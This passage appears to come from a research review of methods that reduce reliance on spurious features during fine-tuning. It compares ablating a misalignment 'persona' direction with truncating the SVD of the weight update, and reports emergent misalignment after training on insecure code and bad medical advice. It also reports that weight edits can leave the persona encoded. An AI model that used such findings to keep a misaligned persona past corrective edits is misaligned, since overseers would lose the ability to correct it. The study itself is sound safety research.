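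In Nadaf's experiment, ablating activations also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained on. That advice is itself misaligned, so the task and the spurious feature may not be separable in these data. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) found a better trade-off with insecure code. Ablating a persona direction during training left 2.0 percent of coherent prose answers misaligned, compared with 5.1 percent for a random direction, and the model still wrote insecure code nearly as often.

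They also found that steering against a persona can backfire. When they steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona throughout training on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24 to 50 percent across three seeds. Steering subtracts a fixed amount of the persona direction instead of projecting it out, so the model may have learned to compensate for the subtraction.

### Truncating the update after training

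Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, need only one training run. They fully fine-tune the model, compute the SVD of each matrix's update, keep the k largest components and delete the rest:

W = W₀ + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ

They tested this on three instruction-tuned models of 0.5, 1 and 7 billion parameters and four classification datasets: MultiNLI, FEVER, Quora Question Pairs and CivilComments. They measured reliance as the gap between accuracy on majority examples, which fit the spurious correlation, and accuracy on minority examples, which don't. For each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, they report the largest reduction in the gap with an accuracy loss of less than two percentage points.

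The gap shrank in all 12, by between 23 percent (the 1-billion-parameter model on MultiNLI) and 68 percent (the 0.5-billion-parameter model on CivilComments), and by more than 30 percent in 11 of them. The best results came from keeping only 5 to 20 percent of the components. The abstract reports up to a fivefold reduction on CivilComments, which would be 80 percent, but the largest reduction in the results table is 68 percent, or about threefold.

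Sun and Troitskii describe the method as label-free. The truncation itself needs no labels, but choosing how many components to keep by the size of the gap requires group labels. They also appear to have chosen this number on the same validation data they report results on, which would make the reductions somewhat optimistic.

Their controls on CivilComments show that the order of the components matters. Keeping the smallest components instead of the largest lowered accuracy faster than it narrowed the gap, and keeping a random selection gave results in between. Training with LoRA at ranks from 16 to 256 did not reproduce the benefit. At low ranks, LoRA sometimes produced a smaller gap, but only because the model had learned the task less well.

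These controls don't rule out the simpler explanation that truncation partly undoes fine-tuning. If the pretrained model relies less on the spurious feature, any step back towards the pretrained weights could shrink the gap. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that their results may combine this effect with selective removal. Their controls don't include multiplying the whole update by a constant below 1, which would be a useful comparison because it shrinks every component by the same factor.

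In one experiment, truncation clearly undid the fine-tuning. In the training data, every negative film review began with a marker and no positive review did. On test data where the marker was equally common in both classes, the fine-tuned model was 51 percent accurate and had a gap of 0.83. The pretrained model was already about 88 percent accurate, with almost no gap. Keeping 5 percent of the components brought accuracy to 87 percent and the gap to 0.04, so the model had almost returned to its starting point.

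The marker made it unnecessary for fine-tuning to learn anything else, but the reviews still expressed sentiment. Sun and Troitskii therefore overstate this when they say that the marker was the only signal fine-tuning could learn. If that were true, there would be no task component to preserve.

### The top or the tail of the spectrum

GRASP blocks the largest component and keeps the others, while truncation keeps the largest components and deletes the rest. If a spurious feature sat in the first component of a full update, truncation would preserve it. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict:

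| | GRASP | Post-hoc truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious feature | persona or political slant | word overlap or mention of a group |
| Training examples that fit it | all, or 70 percent for political slant | most, with exceptions |
| Task | writing text on varied subjects | choosing among a few labels |
| Fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 or 32 | full |
| Apparent location of the spurious part | first component | beyond the first 5 to 20 percent |

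The spectra are also very different. The first component accounted for 60 percent of the update's variance in the medical experiment and 63 percent in the political one. In the full updates, reaching 90 percent of the variance took 73 to 78 percent of all components.

Both results could arise because the largest components contain whatever the training examples reinforce most consistently. The insecure code examples require different skills but share a persona. In MultiNLI, nearly all examples reinforce correct inference, while the exceptions to the overlap rule train the model against using that rule. Sun and Troitskii propose something similar as a working hypothesis, and the assumptions behind GRASP imply it for personas.

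The marker experiment gives this rule limited support. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, keeping 20 percent of the components reduced the gap by only 24 percent, so a feature with no exceptions seems to sit higher in the spectrum than the natural features. But it wasn't concentrated at the very top, since the gap almost disappeared when only 5 percent of the components remained.

The fine-tuning method also affects misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the same insecure code, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. With LoRA, 3.4 percent of answers were misaligned, and the update lay along the persona direction 3.7 times as much as chance would predict. With full fine-tuning, 0.3 percent were misaligned, and the update lay along that direction 1.4 times as much as chance would predict. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too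 little capacity to encode the narrow skill separately, so training draws on a persona the model already has.

But full fine-tuning doesn't always put a spurious feature in the smaller components of the update. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, about 22 percent of a model's answers were misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only the largest components of that update, misalignment rose steadily with the number kept. It was close to its full rate at 256 components, which is 5 percent of the 5,120 in the model's largest matrices. Truncation as severe as Sun and Troitskii's would therefore have left most of the misalignment. This result comes from one training run, and the persona may be part of the task on these data.

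Researchers could separate the explanations by fine-tuning one model on one dataset with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, while varying the share of examples that fit the spurious correlation. If consistency determines the location, the feature should move up the spectrum as exceptions become rarer, whichever method they use. If rank determines it, the feature should move when they switch methods without changing the data. They would need to run the same tests on each update: deleting the first component, deleting the tail, deleting random components and shrinking everything equally. A LoRA run on data without a spurious feature would also show whether a dominant first component is unusual.

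### Reliance without a measure of encoding

Neither the GRASP nor the truncation experiments probed the resulting models' hidden states for the spurious feature. In the GRASP paper, "probe" refers to the direction being blocked, and Sun and Troitskii leave probing the update's components to future work. Both sets of experiments therefore show that the models rely less on the spurious feature, but they don't measure whether the models still encode it.

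GRASP is designed not to remove the pretrained encoding of a persona, so at least that encoding should stay in place. Standard fine-tuning makes a feature such as word overlap easier to extract. Truncation might weaken the encoding of such a feature by moving the weights back towards the pretrained model.

A test by Nadaf suggests that editing weights can leave a feature encoded. Nadaf projected the persona directions out of a fine-tuned model's weights, then extracted the persona from the model's activations again. About 97 percent of it lay within the directions that the edit was supposed to clear. Adding the persona to the activations also brought back misalignment at the same strength as before the edit.
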